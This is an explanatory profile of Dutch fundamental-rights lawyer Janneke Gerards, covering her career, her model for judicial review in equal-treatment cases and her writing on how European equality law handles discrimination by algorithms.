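# Janneke Gerards: professor of fundamental rights law and author on algorithms and discrimination

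## Who is Janneke Gerards, and what posts has she held?

Janneke Gerards (born 1976) is a Dutch constitutional lawyer who specialises in fundamental rights, the basic rights that a constitution or treaty guarantees people against the state. She is a State Councillor in the Advisory Division of the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government and parliament on draft laws. She is also professor of European fundamental rights law at Utrecht University one day a week, according to the Council of Europe's profile *Janneke Gerards*, online in August 2026.

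Most of her scholarship is about courts, in particular the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) and the European Union's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Her work on algorithms is connected to equal treatment law, which Utrecht University lists as one of her main fields. When a public authority uses software to choose whom to check for fraud, some people are treated differently from others. Lawyers had decades of rules and case law on unequal treatment before software was used this way, and Gerards knew that case law well. She studied algorithmic discrimination with the lawyer Raphaële Xenidis for the European Equality Law Network, a group of legal experts, and developed FRAIA, a questionnaire for discussing an algorithm's effects on fundamental rights, with researchers of the Utrecht Data School.

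### University career

Gerards earned her law degree at Maastricht University in 1998, specialising in constitutional and administrative law (roughly, how the state is organised and what public authorities may do to citizens). She stayed in Maastricht's Department of Public Law as a junior researcher and then assistant professor, and earned her doctorate there in 2002 with a thesis on how judges should assess unequal treatment. That year she was also a visiting researcher at the University of Michigan.

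Leiden University hired Gerards as associate professor in 2003 and made her full professor of constitutional and administrative law in 2005, when she was 28 or 29. In 2011 she moved to Radboud University Nijmegen, where she first held a research chair in fundamental rights law, then held a chair in European law and ran the department for international and European law. She has been at Utrecht University since April 2016. These dates come from Utrecht University.

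Her chairs have covered national constitutional law, EU law and fundamental rights, and much of her research concerns how these affect one another. A Dutch judge may have to apply all three in one case. Her handbook *General Principles of the European Convention on Human Rights* reached a second edition in 2023, and she also edited a handbook on European and international fundamental rights. She is editor-in-chief of EHRC Updates, an open-access platform that publishes Dutch summaries of judgments from the European courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg, along with peer-reviewed comments on them.

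According to an older Venice Commission profile, she worked at Utrecht within the Montaigne Centre, which studies the rule of law and the administration of justice, and within the university's research area Governing the Digital Society. Utrecht University's page *Prof. mr. Janneke Gerards* lists law and technology among her areas of expertise, alongside more traditional subjects. She also made an online course on human rights in open societies with Antoine Buyse and Paulien de Morree in 2016, which has reached more than 50,000 people.

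### The Academy of Arts and Sciences

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) elected Gerards as a member in 2015. Membership is for life and based on scholarly achievement. According to the KNAW's *Academy policy* page, Dutch law requires the Academy to serve as a learned society for all disciplines, manage national research institutes and advise the government on science.

Sitting members of the KNAW choose its new members. Under the current procedure, which may differ in detail from that of 2015, juries of members draw up a shortlist, consult at least three outside referees and submit a final list for a vote in April. The KNAW normally admits at most 18 ordinary members a year this way. In 2015 it elected 16, 11 of them to its Science Division, leaving five places for all other fields, including law, according to NWO-I's *KNAW elects 16 new members* (2015).

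Between 2006 and 2011, Gerards was a member and also chair of The Young Academy, a platform within the KNAW where researchers from different disciplines take positions on science and science policy. She later chaired the KNAW's Research Integrity Commission, which deals with complaints about research misconduct, and its standing committee on the freedom of science.

The second of these committees deals with academic freedom, meaning researchers' freedom to do research, publish their findings and teach as they see fit. In May 2025 it reported that this freedom was under growing pressure in the Netherlands. In *Academische vrijheid in Nederland*, Nollkaemper, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) pointed to threats against scholars who speak in public, a bill on "knowledge security" that would limit researchers' choice of partners, and a drop in the country's score on the international Academic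 Freedom Index from 0.92 in 2019 to 0.76 in 2024. Gerards took part in the preparatory work but had handed over the chair by the time the report appeared, and she is not listed as an author.

In April 2026 Utrecht University still listed her as chair of the committee, a year after Nollkaemper and colleagues had called her its former chair. The university's profile was evidently out of date. The newer Council of Europe profile is more reliable. It lists the post as a past one, along with her work as a deputy judge, her seat on a committee of the EU's rights agency and her role as chair of the human rights institute's advisory council.

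### Public offices

Gerards was a deputy judge at the court of appeal in The Hague, where she focused on fundamental rights cases. Deputy judges in the Netherlands sit part-time alongside another job, which is common for law professors. The court suited her specialism because people who sue the Dutch State over its policies usually do so in The Hague, and this court hears the appeals.

Her other posts were on two state commissions, which are temporary groups of experts that the government asks to study and advise on a large question. The first, on reform of the Constitution, began work in 2009 and reported in 2010. Among other things, it recommended adding a right to a fair trial, which the Dutch Constitution did not contain in general form until 2022. The second, the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, started in 2022 to research discrimination in Dutch society, including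 by the government's own services, and to advise the government on what to do about it.

She sat on the scientific committee of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, a group of independent experts who safeguard the quality of the agency's research. The agency, based in Vienna, collects evidence on fundamental rights in the member states and advises EU institutions, but it cannot decide individual complaints.

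She remains a substitute member of the Venice Commission, so she can stand in for the Dutch member. The Commission, officially the European Commission for Democracy through Law, gives legal opinions on constitutions and laws, often while these are still in draft. A government planning to change how it appoints judges, for example, may ask the Venice Commission whether the plan is compatible with European standards. The Commission belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, and is unrelated to the European Commission in Brussels.

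Gerards also served on a commission on the future of legal aid and on the human rights commission of the council that advises the government on foreign affairs. She chaired the advisory council of the Netherlands Human Rights Institute, the national body to which people can bring complaints of discrimination. Of all these posts, only the judgeship gave her the power to make decisions. The others gave her long practice in telling governments what the law requires before a dispute reaches a court, which is also her current job.

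### The Council of State

The Council of State (in Dutch, Raad van State) advises on legislation and is also the country's highest general administrative court, the last instance for many disputes between citizens and public authorities. Its *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025) describes the divisions that carry out these two tasks as independent and strictly separate. Gerards belongs to the Advisory Division, so she does not judge cases there. Councillors could once sit in both divisions, but the last of those double appointments ended in 2024, according to the Council's recruitment note, *Kwaliteiten waarmee rekening moet worden gehouden bij werving en selectie van staatsraden* (2025).

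The same note helps to explain why the Council would want someone like her. The Division values broad experience at least as much as specialist knowledge, and does not try to have a specialist for every area of law. But it must always have top experts in constitutional law, European law and public international law, because checking bills against the Constitution is such a large part of its work.

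The Raad van State's *Advisering in 2025* reports that the Division had 13 State Councillors and completed 312 requests for advice that year, taking 48 days on average. Most of the requests concerned bills and draft decrees. A State Councillor attends the Division's weekly meeting, works in two of the sections that prepare opinions and sits on at least one special committee. The Raad van State's *Vacature Staatsraden* (2025), a notice for other seats in the Division, gives the job as four days a week, which is consistent with Gerards's one day at Utrecht.

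The Division gives its opinions as a body. In its opinion on long-term support for the earthquake region of Groningen, for instance, the Raad van State writes of what "the Division" recognises and understands. A footnote names one councillor, but only to record that this person took no part in the preparation, discussion or decision. Even if Gerards had helped to prepare an opinion on a bill about algorithms, it would not be evidence of her own position. Her views are in the work she has published under her own name.

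The advice is also limited because it does not bind anyone. The government counted eight bills in ten years that it had sent to the lower house despite serious objections from the Division, according to its answers to parliamentary questions about the 2026 budget in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag houdende een lijst van vragen*. That is a small number, given that the Division issued 351 opinions on legislation in 2024 alone and that about 11 per cent of its opinions in 2025 ended in a negative conclusion. But the count leaves out bills that the government changed or dropped after the advice, so it is a poor measure of the Division's influence.

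### Why treaties matter so much to Dutch lawyers

The Division's check on bills matters more because Dutch courts cannot repeat all of it later. Article 120 of the Dutch Constitution bars them from ruling on whether an act of parliament is constitutional. In its 1989 *Harmonisatiewet* judgment, the Dutch Supreme Court considered an act that cut back the enrolment rights of people who were already studying. The judges agreed that the act violated the students' legitimate expectations, but held that they had no power to set it aside.

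Article 94 of the same Constitution, however, requires courts to leave a Dutch rule unapplied, even one in an act of parliament, if it conflicts with a treaty provision that is binding on everyone. In December 2021 the Supreme Court used a treaty to give relief to savers whom the state had taxed on an assumed return well above what they had actually earned. It found that the tax violated their right to property and the ban on discrimination. If the savers could have relied only on the Dutch Constitution, Article 120 would have stood in their way, as it did for the students.

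The treaty in the savers' case was the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), which dates from 1950 and binds all member states of the Council of Europe. It protects, among other things, private life, free expression and the right to a fair trial. National courts apply it first. Someone who has tried every useful remedy at home can then complain to the Strasbourg Court. If the court finds a violation, its judgment binds the state to put matters right, but the court cannot strike down a national law itself.

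The European Union has its own list of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights (the EU Charter), which has been binding since 2009. It applies to the EU's institutions, and to member states only when they carry out EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg makes the final decision on how to interpret it. A single Dutch measure can easily fall under both the Convention and the EU Charter. For example, a government database of personal data affects private life, which the Convention protects, and is also subject to EU data protection law, so the EU Charter applies too.

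Both texts forbid discrimination, which lawyers divide into two forms. Each involves a protected ground, a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law forbids treating people differently without justification. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of such a ground, as when an employer rejects a candidate for being a woman. Indirect discrimination is applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. EU equality legislation generally permits direct distinctions by sex or ethnic origin only under exceptions listed in the legislation, but it permits a rule with an indirect effect if there is a good enough reason for it. The Strasbourg Court is less rigid and asks for both forms whether the state has an objective and reasonable justification.

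Courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a reason is good enough. For example, Greece required all candidates for its police school to be at least 1.70 metres tall, and a woman named Marie-Eleni Kalliri was shorter than that. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men, so in 2017 the Court of Justice had to consider whether Greece could justify it.

- Does the measure have a legitimate aim? Yes: the police have to be able to do their work.
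- Does it help to reach that aim? This was doubtful. Some police work needs physical strength, but much of it does not, and tall people are not necessarily strong.
- Does it go no further than needed? Probably not, since the school could test candidates' physical fitness directly.
- Is it worth its cost to the right? A court gets to this question only if the measure has survived the others, and the height rule seemed unlikely to. The Court of Justice left the final check to the Greek judges.

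The outcome depends a good deal on how closely the judges examine the police's reasons. A court would have let the rule stand at the second question if it took the police's word that height matters, but not if it demanded evidence. In her doctorate, Gerards studied when courts should demand evidence and when they should defer.

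## How does she think courts should decide cases about fundamental rights?

Gerards thinks judges should go through a fixed series of questions, including how strict to be with the state, and give reasons for each answer. She developed this approach for equality cases in her doctoral thesis, *Rechterlijke toetsing aan het gelijkheidsbeginsel* (2002), and later took up similar questions about the case law of the European Court of Human Rights as a whole.

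### A model for equality cases

Gerards's *Judicial Review in Equal Treatment Cases* (2005), the English edition of the thesis, starts from the problem that equality provisions often give judges little guidance. Article 1 of the Dutch Constitution, for example, requires equal treatment in equal circumstances, but judges cannot tell from it which circumstances are equal or what would justify a difference in treatment. Courts therefore develop their own methods and may decide similar cases differently, which Gerards considers bad for both legal certainty and equality itself.

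She compared the case law of the Strasbourg Court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the US Supreme Court and the Dutch courts, along with the opinions of the Equal Treatment Commission, which then handled discrimination complaints in the Netherlands. The US Supreme Court had the most explicit system. It requires only a rational basis for most laws, but applies "strict scrutiny" to distinctions by race and an intermediate test to distinctions by sex. She built one general model from legal theory and these comparisons. The Dutch edition won three prizes.

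Many courts begin an equality case by asking whether the two people or groups are comparable. This approach goes back to Aristotle's formula that like cases should be treated alike, and unlike cases differently in proportion to the difference. In her 2005 chapter *Proportionaliteit en gelijke behandeling*, Gerards points out that the answer depends heavily on the standard of comparison. Two candidates for a manager's job may have similar training and leadership skills but different tastes in music, so the choice of standard largely decides the case.

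Asking whether two groups are comparable can also end a case too early. Van der Mussele, a trainee lawyer in Belgium, had to defend poor clients without pay, while judges and interpreters were paid for such cases. In 1983 the Strasbourg Court found the professions too different to compare, and did not examine whether the differences were large enough to explain why he should work for nothing.

Gerards would drop this question. A court using her model asks only whether someone is worse off than someone else, then examines the reasons. She prefers "disadvantage" to "unequal treatment" because identical treatment can also disadvantage people. Greece, for instance, barred people with a serious criminal conviction from becoming chartered accountants. Iakovos Thlimmenos had such a conviction because he had refused military service on religious grounds. The Greek authorities treated him like any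 other convict, and in 2000 the Strasbourg Court ruled that this was wrong.

The drawback is that a court that no longer filters out cases at the start has to hear a justification for almost any law, since nearly every law leaves somebody worse off. It could not and should not examine every tax rule as closely as a racial distinction, so the model depends on courts varying how strictly they review laws.

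### What makes review strict or lenient

Gerards groups the relevant factors under the distinction itself, the interest that it harms, and the aim and policy field of whoever made it.

Some grounds of distinction are more "suspect" than others. A judge can consider whether the group has a history of disadvantage, whether it faces prejudice, whether there is a consensus against using the characteristic, and how relevant the characteristic is to someone's daily functioning. Gerards notes that a higher tax bill is harder to justify by skin colour than by income. The interest at stake also matters, since losing a building permit is usually less serious than being shut out of a job. Judges have reason to be lenient about complicated economic policy, where parliament and government are usually better placed to choose.

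Under lenient review, a court accepts a plausible explanation. For example, when taxpayers were in different situations, the tax chamber of the Dutch Supreme Court would object to the size of a difference in treatment only if it was obviously disproportionate. In 2005 Gerards knew of no case in which the chamber had found such a disproportion. Under strict review, the state has to provide evidence and show that it had no milder option.

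### One case, step by step

Siegmund Karner lived in a flat in Vienna that his male partner rented. After the partner died in 1994, the landlord wanted Karner out. Austrian law allowed a tenant's "life companion" to take over the lease, but the Austrian Supreme Court held that lawmakers had not meant companions of the same sex. The Strasbourg Court ruled on the case in 2003. It did not use Gerards's model, but the model's steps fit the case well:

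1. **Disadvantage.** Karner lost the right to stay in a home that he could have kept if his partner had been a woman. A court does not have to decide first whether the two kinds of couple are alike.
2. **Strictness.** Gay people had long faced prejudice, and the interest at stake was a home. Both point to strict review, and the Strasbourg Court did require "particularly serious reasons".
3. **Aim.** Austria wanted to protect the traditional family. The Court accepted this as a legitimate aim, though a rather abstract one.
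4. **Fit.** Did the rule pick out the right people? Austria also protected unmarried couples of different sexes, with or without children, so the rule matched the aim only loosely. Gerards found that the two European courts lacked this step, which she took from American law.
5. **Suitability.** Did the exclusion help to reach the aim? It is hard to see what a family gains when a bereaved gay man loses his lease.
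6. **Necessity.** Could Austria have protected families without excluding gay partners? The Court held that Austria had to show that the exclusion was necessary, and it had not done so.
7. **Balance.** Was the gain worth the harm to Karner? Austria had already failed on necessity, so the answer no longer mattered.

Karner won, although he had died in 2000. Under lenient review he might well have lost, because judges could have accepted the protection of the family as a good enough reason. So the most important value judgment in the case came at the second step. Gerards's factors improve matters by making that judgment visible, but a judge still has to decide how much prejudice or how broad a consensus is enough.

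Another doubt is whether one model can suit all courts. Niels Petersen argues in *Equality and its discontents* that courts use four main frameworks for equality, which differ because judges understand equality differently and defer to politicians to different degrees. In most common law countries judges concentrate on discrimination, while in many continental countries they review fairly strictly whether a distinction is reasonable, even if no suspect ground is involved. Petersen is not replying to Gerards, but if he is right, vague provisions only partly explain why courts diverge, and a shared list of questions would not make them agree. Her model allows for such differences because its strictness varies, but the more courts use that flexibility, the less uniformity the model can bring.

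Gerards's later work gives some support to this doubt. In *Non-Discrimination, the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), she used four examples to show that the two European courts still diverged on discrimination, and called for alignment. A year later she discussed a common explanation for the differences, that EU equality law had an economic purpose from the start and the Convention did not. This explanation attributes the differences to the purpose of the law, as Petersen would expect.

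### The margin of appreciation and the necessity test

The Strasbourg Court adjusts how strictly it reviews states through the margin of appreciation, the room it leaves a state to use its own judgment. The margin tends to be narrow if an important personal right is at stake or if most European states agree on the matter, and wide if the national authorities are better placed to decide. These factors often conflict. In 2010, for example, the Court acknowledged that most European states allowed abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did, but still left Ireland a wide margin because the moral question was so sensitive.

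Gerards argues that the Court does not explain these choices well enough. In discrimination cases, it demands "very weighty reasons" only for differences in treatment based on certain grounds, such as sex, nationality and birth outside marriage. Gerards found it unclear how the judges chose these grounds. European consensus seemed to matter, but they did not always say so. She also noticed that they rarely weighed the reasons, although the formula implies that they should. In practice, the formula mostly made them stricter about the link between the measure and its aim.

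Her handbook *General Principles of the European Convention on Human Rights* is more neutral and explains how the Court generally approaches its cases and which tools it uses. For many rights, the Court first asks whether the complaint falls under the right and whether the state has interfered with it. If so, the interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society".

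The last of these conditions, necessity, is the vaguest and decides most of the difficult cases. The Court may discuss a "pressing social need", "relevant and sufficient" reasons and a fair balance in a single paragraph. In her 2013 article *How to Improve the Necessity Test of the European Court of Human Rights?*, Gerards proposed separating the questions, much as she does in her equality model. The Court would first ask whether the measure works and whether a milder one would be enough, before weighing the interests against each other. Judges can answer the first two questions largely from evidence, but there is no common scale for weighing, say, national security against private life.

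The Court has only partly taken this up. Eva Brems and Laurens Lavrysen studied its use of less restrictive alternatives up to 2013 and found that it considered them occasionally, according to the blog Strasbourg Observers (2018). In 2012 the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, endorsed a version of the test in two Swiss cases, and its approach seemed to be changing. But a year later, in *Animal Defenders International*, a case about a British ban on political advertising on television and radio, the Grand Chamber said that the central question was not whether Britain could have chosen a milder rule but whether parliament had stayed within its margin.

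### The Nijmegen lecture: which interests are fundamental rights?

Gerards's 2011 inaugural lecture at Nijmegen was about an earlier stage of a case, when the Court decides whether a complaint concerns a fundamental right at all. The Court was under pressure at the time, with 152,000 cases pending in January 2012 and fury in Britain over its judgments on prisoners' voting rights. In the English version, *The Prism of Fundamental Rights* (2012), Gerards attributes much of the criticism of the Court to its gradual widening of the Convention's scope.

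She compares a fundamental right to a prism, which splits light into colours that run into one another. Respect for private life, for instance, can cover secret surveillance, the choice of a partner, eviction and personal data. Applicants have good reason to look for further aspects of a right. A farmer who has to put down his cattle because of a plague can complain about lost income, but he has a better chance if he can invoke the right to property. The Court then compares his complaint with earlier ones and, if they are similar enough, applies the Convention to his as well.

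Her main example is social security. Until 1996 the Court treated a benefit as property only if it was directly linked to contributions the person had paid. In *Gaygusuz* it slightly loosened this requirement without clearly explaining the change. People then brought cases about schemes funded by both contributions and taxes, and many succeeded in having their benefits recognised as property. By 2005 the distinction had become so unclear that the Court abandoned it and treated all benefits as property, even those funded entirely by taxes. Gerards warns that judges who proceed in this way can reach a result they would never have chosen.

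She wanted the Court to define rights more precisely and leave other interests to the states. It could ask how directly an interest relates to basic values such as human dignity, whether European states agree that it is fundamental, and what its own earlier judgments have in common. Some pollution cases already showed how this might work. The Court required proof that the nuisance had actually harmed health, and it also required that the authorities had known about the danger and could have acted. The Grand Chamber would set such criteria, and smaller formations would apply them.

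The legal scholar Gunnar Beck argued that this cannot succeed, because people will always disagree about what fundamental rights mean. Gerards answers in a footnote that this is true to a certain extent, but that giving no definition "is not very attractive either". Her reply is fair, because courts have to set some limit on what counts as a fundamental right, and it is better if people can see what that limit is.

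Her social security example raises a harder problem. The Court nearly always leaves states a wide margin on benefits, and Gerards concludes that it could exclude some social rights from the Convention in future. She notes in a footnote that the Court is stricter if the state discriminates on a suspect ground. Excluding those rights could remove this protection, because Article 14, the Convention's main ban on discrimination, applies only to matters within the scope of another Convention right. Gaygusuz, a Turkish worker in Austria, was refused emergency assistance because of his nationality. He won because the Court treated the assistance as property. Under a narrower definition of property, he might have had no case, and others who face discrimination over benefits might have none either. A separate protocol contains a general ban, but many states, including France and the United Kingdom,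 have not ratified it.

### Procedural review

In the same lecture, Gerards proposed that procedural review should come before substantive review. The Court would look first at how carefully a state reached its decision, and only then at whether the decision was acceptable.

The British cases show the difference this can make. In 2005 the Court ruled against Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners, partly because it found no evidence that parliament had ever weighed whether banning all of them was proportionate. In *Animal Defenders*, the Court accepted the advertising ban by nine votes to eight and gave much weight to how thoroughly parliament and the British courts had examined it. This approach spares the judges of an international court from having to claim that they know better than a parliament what good policy is, and it gives governments a reason to consider people's rights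 before they act.

Gerards and Brems edited *Procedural Review in European Fundamental Rights Cases* (2017). Gerards's own chapter is a typology, and Utrecht University lists another from 2024. A typology is useful because the Court uses procedural facts in different ways. A failure to investigate a suspicious death can itself violate the Convention. In other cases, a careful procedure leads the Court to allow the state a wider margin, or is just one of several arguments in the state's favour.

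An obvious objection is that courts may be too lenient with states, since a parliament can debate a bill at length and still pass a law that is harsh on people with little political influence. In *Garib*, a single mother living on benefits wanted to move to another house in her Rotterdam neighbourhood. The city refused her a permit because newcomers to the region needed income from work to get one for that neighbourhood. In 2017 the Grand Chamber found no violation, by twelve votes to five, partly because of the quality of the parliamentary debate.

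This objection applies less to Gerards's proposal than to a purely procedural test, because the Court would still consider the substance. Her equality model could also help, since under it judges who find a suspect ground should review strictly, however good the debate was. But the Court has not demanded very weighty reasons for distinctions based on poverty, so the model would probably not have helped Garib.

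### Less open balancing

The Strasbourg Court is well known for open balancing, in which judges set out the interests on both sides and decide which weigh more in the particular case. In *Moving Away from Open Judicial Balancing Review* (2023), Gerards predicted that in judging Covid-19 restrictions, the Court would rely much less on open balancing than on procedural review and reasoning by analogy with earlier cases.

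Vaccination cases could work this way. In 2021 the Court accepted Czech rules that fined parents and kept young children out of nursery school if the children had not had compulsory vaccinations against well-known diseases. Judges hearing a complaint about a Covid-19 vaccine could ask how closely it resembled the Czech case, instead of weighing public health against personal autonomy from scratch.

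The prediction partly matches the procedural review Gerards had recommended in her Nijmegen lecture. But she had also warned there about reasoning by analogy. The lecture and the article don't quite conflict, since the lecture was mainly about whether a right applies and the article is about whether a restriction is proportionate. Still, the same risk applies to both questions. If the Court compares a new restriction with a case that was not very similar, it may approve something it would have rejected after looking at the interests directly.

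### The Utrecht lecture

Gerards gave her inaugural lecture at Utrecht on 29 March 2017, according to Utrecht University. The lecture, *Grondrechten onder spanning* ("Fundamental rights under strain"), was about protecting these rights in a complex society. She also wrote about subjects beyond the courts, in 2017 about the dark side of the "doe-democratie", in which citizens take on public tasks themselves, and in 2019 about fundamental rights in the platform economy. A method designed for judges is harder to use in such settings, because a court can only ask for reasons after someone has noticed a disadvantage and brought a case.

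## Why did she turn to algorithms, and what does she say about discrimination by them?

Gerards's work on algorithms began with a commission from the Dutch interior ministry to study how new technology might affect fundamental rights. She later argued that European equality law does not fully address discrimination by algorithms, because most of it protects only a short list of characteristics, while an algorithm can sort people by almost any characteristic.

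In *Discriminated by an algorithm*, a Utrecht University interview about the ministry's study, Gerards says that developers of new technology invite ethicists but hardly ever lawyers, who tend to start writing rules when people are already using it. She wanted lawyers to join earlier and to learn more about technology. She doesn't say what drew her personally to algorithms.

Some of the questions were familiar to her. In 2004 and 2005 she worked on two books about genetic discrimination, such as when an insurer rejects someone because of a gene that makes an illness more likely. As with many algorithms, the decision depends on a prediction that may be wrong for that person. According to Utrecht University, she also published articles in 2008 and 2011 on whether equality laws should have open or closed lists of protected grounds. That question later became the subject of her most detailed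 article on algorithms.

### The study for the ministry

Earlier Dutch reports on digital technology had mostly dealt with privacy and data protection. In *Algoritmes en grondrechten* (2018), Gerards, Remco Nehmelman and Max Vetzo left out data protection and looked at four groups of rights: privacy, equality, freedoms such as free speech and the vote, and procedural rights such as a fair trial. Nehmelman was a professor of constitutional law at Utrecht, and Vetzo was a master's student who, Gerards said, did an important part of the research.

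They studied Big Data (the analysis of very large, varied datasets), the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and send data) and artificial intelligence, all of which depend on algorithms. The study was a "quick scan" of literature and case law, with no tests of actual systems. Some of it describes expectations, because the effects were still hard to predict.

The researchers found the most serious problems in equal treatment and procedural rights, Interior Minister Kajsa Ollongren told parliament in her reply, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019). Algorithms can repeat prejudices in the data, and people often cannot find out how an algorithm reached its result.

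Gerards explained in the interview how these problems reinforce each other. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination has to fight an employer that has the algorithm. The employer can refuse to show how it works because the maker owns the rights, or say it only used the software. This threatens "equality of arms", the principle that both sides in a case should have a fair chance to argue it. The judge may not be able to find out how the algorithm works either.

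Courts have solved part of this problem. In 2017 the Council of State ruled that when a public authority bases a decision on an automated process, people must be able to check and dispute the choices, data and assumptions behind it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency had to explain in understandable terms how it had used a customer's data. The customer, in Austria, could not get a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide what the customer could see. But such an explanation covers only one person's score, and a discrimination claim usually also requires figures on how the company treated others.

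### Gaps in EU equality law

For *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2021), national experts from 31 countries answered a questionnaire about the use of algorithms and the law that applied to it. They reported no new legislation aimed specifically at algorithmic discrimination, and courts in most of the countries had not yet heard a case about it.

One gap is that EU law forbids some kinds of discrimination in fewer areas of life than others. It forbids discrimination by ethnic origin both at work and in the sale of goods and services, but discrimination by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. An online shop that used an algorithm to charge older people more would not violate the EU's equality directives, although it might violate national law. The EU rules on sex discrimination in goods and services do not cover media, advertising and education.

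Gerards and Xenidis describe an experiment in which researchers placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting them by sex or race. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed advertisements for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was 85 per cent female, and advertisements for lumberjacks to an audience that was 90 per cent male. EU equality law covers access to work, and in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. The Institute's rulings are not binding, but this one suggests that existing law can deal with discrimination by some algorithms.

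Another gap concerns discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, could get a survivor's pension for his male partner only if they had entered a civil partnership before he turned 60, which Ireland did not yet allow. In 2016 the Court of Justice looked at age and sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground, and refused to recognise a new category for the two together. Algorithms make this gap more serious because they often combine many characteristics, and nobody may be able to tell which of them decided the outcome.

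Gerards and Xenidis also ask how closely a proxy must match a protected ground before the law should treat the two as equivalent. The Court of Justice has treated pregnancy this way since 1990, so an employer who rejects a woman for being pregnant directly discriminates on the basis of sex. With an algorithm, the match is rarely so clear. They mention possible thresholds of nearly 100, 90 or 80 per cent overlap, but do not choose one. Where courts cannot trace how an algorithm works, Gerards and Xenidis expect them to use indirect discrimination as a "refuge". This would give companies more room to justify what they did and make outcomes harder to predict.

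They recommend recognising discrimination by a combination of grounds and adopting a draft directive, under negotiation since 2008, that would extend protection outside work. They also propose certifying algorithms and creating an EU equality body that could bring cases, since the burden on individual victims is too heavy. They summarise their advice on prevention, training, openness and testing under the acronym PROTECT. The EU has not created the proposed equality body, but directives from 2024 gave member states until June 2026 to let their national equality bodies take part in court cases.

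### Proxies, and features that no law protects

Checks by DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, are a real example of proxies. DUO checked whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home really lived away from home, and chose whom to check partly by type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Although it did not use ethnic origin, it checked a disproportionate number of students with a non-European migration background, according to *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology.

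In principle, equality law can treat these cases as indirect discrimination. It has more trouble when the people put at a disadvantage share no protected ground. Some Dutch insurers, for example, charged more for car insurance if the driver's house number included a letter, such as 4A. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022), Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a professor of information technology and law at Radboud University, ask which kind of equality law could cover both situations.

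They compare the two using the example of an invented electricity company. Its records show that bad debts are common among customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. Over five years, 5 per cent of these customers disappeared owing an average of €1,000. The company now asks everyone in the group for a €1,000 deposit, and their neighbours for €100.

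In one version, 90 per cent of the group has dark skin, though the company doesn't know this. In the other, the group has the same mix of ethnic origins and the same share of women as the whole country. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit this second version is far-fetched. It also still involves a protected ground, because a range of birth years distinguishes people by age, but EU law does not forbid that in the sale of electricity.

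They argue that the deposit can be unfair even in the mixed group. If most of the group's members are poor, the deposit increases inequality. Customers may not see what their car has to do with paying bills, and 95 per cent of them have never left a debt but have to pay the deposit anyway.

### Closed, open and semi-closed lists

A **closed list** protects only the grounds it names, as in the EU's equality directives. Parliaments or governments choose the grounds, which gives the list democratic legitimacy, and companies can see from it what to avoid. Lawmakers also condemn discrimination against gay people more clearly by naming sexual orientation than by making a general promise of equality.

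But a closed list goes out of date, and if the law also lists the permitted exceptions, people look for ways around them. Dutch blood banks used to refuse gay men because of the risk of HIV. Dutch equality law had no exception for public health, so in 1998 the Equal Treatment Commission said the rule distinguished people by sexual behaviour. That made it indirect discrimination, which the law allowed the blood banks to justify.

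With an **open list**, the law names no grounds. Article 20 of the EU Charter, for instance, states only that everyone is equal before the law. People can challenge any difference in treatment, including one lawmakers never thought of. The drawback is that companies don't know in advance what they may do, much depends on the views of individual judges, and courts may have to spend time on trivial complaints, such as one about slightly different taxes on two types of car.

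A **semi-closed list** names some grounds but leaves room for others. Article 14 of the Convention forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race or religion, and ends its list with "other status". Judges can compare a new ground with the listed ones and be stricter if it involves similar prejudice or stereotypes.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer the semi-closed list. They would also like a semi-closed list of exceptions in equality law generally, but they consider this unworkable for algorithms because no lawmaker could write useful examples for uses as varied as online pricing, police work and medical diagnosis. They would therefore let organisations offer any justification that passes the proportionality test, which gives their proposal the same structure as Article 14.

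The deposit would come out roughly as follows:

| | 90 per cent of the group has dark skin | The group mirrors the population |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed list** | A customer can claim indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, but first needs evidence of the link. The company can then try to justify the deposit. | No claim. |
| **Open list** | The company has to justify the deposit. The judge decides how strict to be, without a list for guidance. | The same. |
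| **Semi-closed list** | The company needs weighty reasons, because the group closely resembles one on the list. | The company has to justify the deposit, but a reasonable explanation will probably do. |

The company has a legitimate aim, and a deposit helps to reach it. But 19 reliable customers have to hand over €1,000 for every one who leaves a debt, and the company could look at people's own payment records instead. A court would probably reject the deposit under strict review but might accept it under lenient review. So with a semi-closed list, customers in the mixed group could have their case heard but might not get their money back. They would have a better chance if most of them were poor and the court came to see poverty as a suspect ground, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius hope will happen over time.

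The customers might not even get a hearing. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledge that the Strasbourg Court does not accept every characteristic as an "other status". A court that followed this example could hold that driving a certain car is not a status, which would leave the customers no better off than under a closed list. If courts accept every characteristic, companies have little more certainty than under an open list. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that their system offers limited certainty, but they don't say which characteristics courts should accept.

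They would keep the existing directives and add a general clause to national law as a safety net, which people could use against both public authorities and companies. Article 14 and the EU Charter's semi-closed list are too limited in scope to serve this purpose. Article 1 of the Dutch Constitution also has a semi-closed list, but Article 120 bars courts from reviewing acts of parliament against it, and it is hard to invoke directly against a company.

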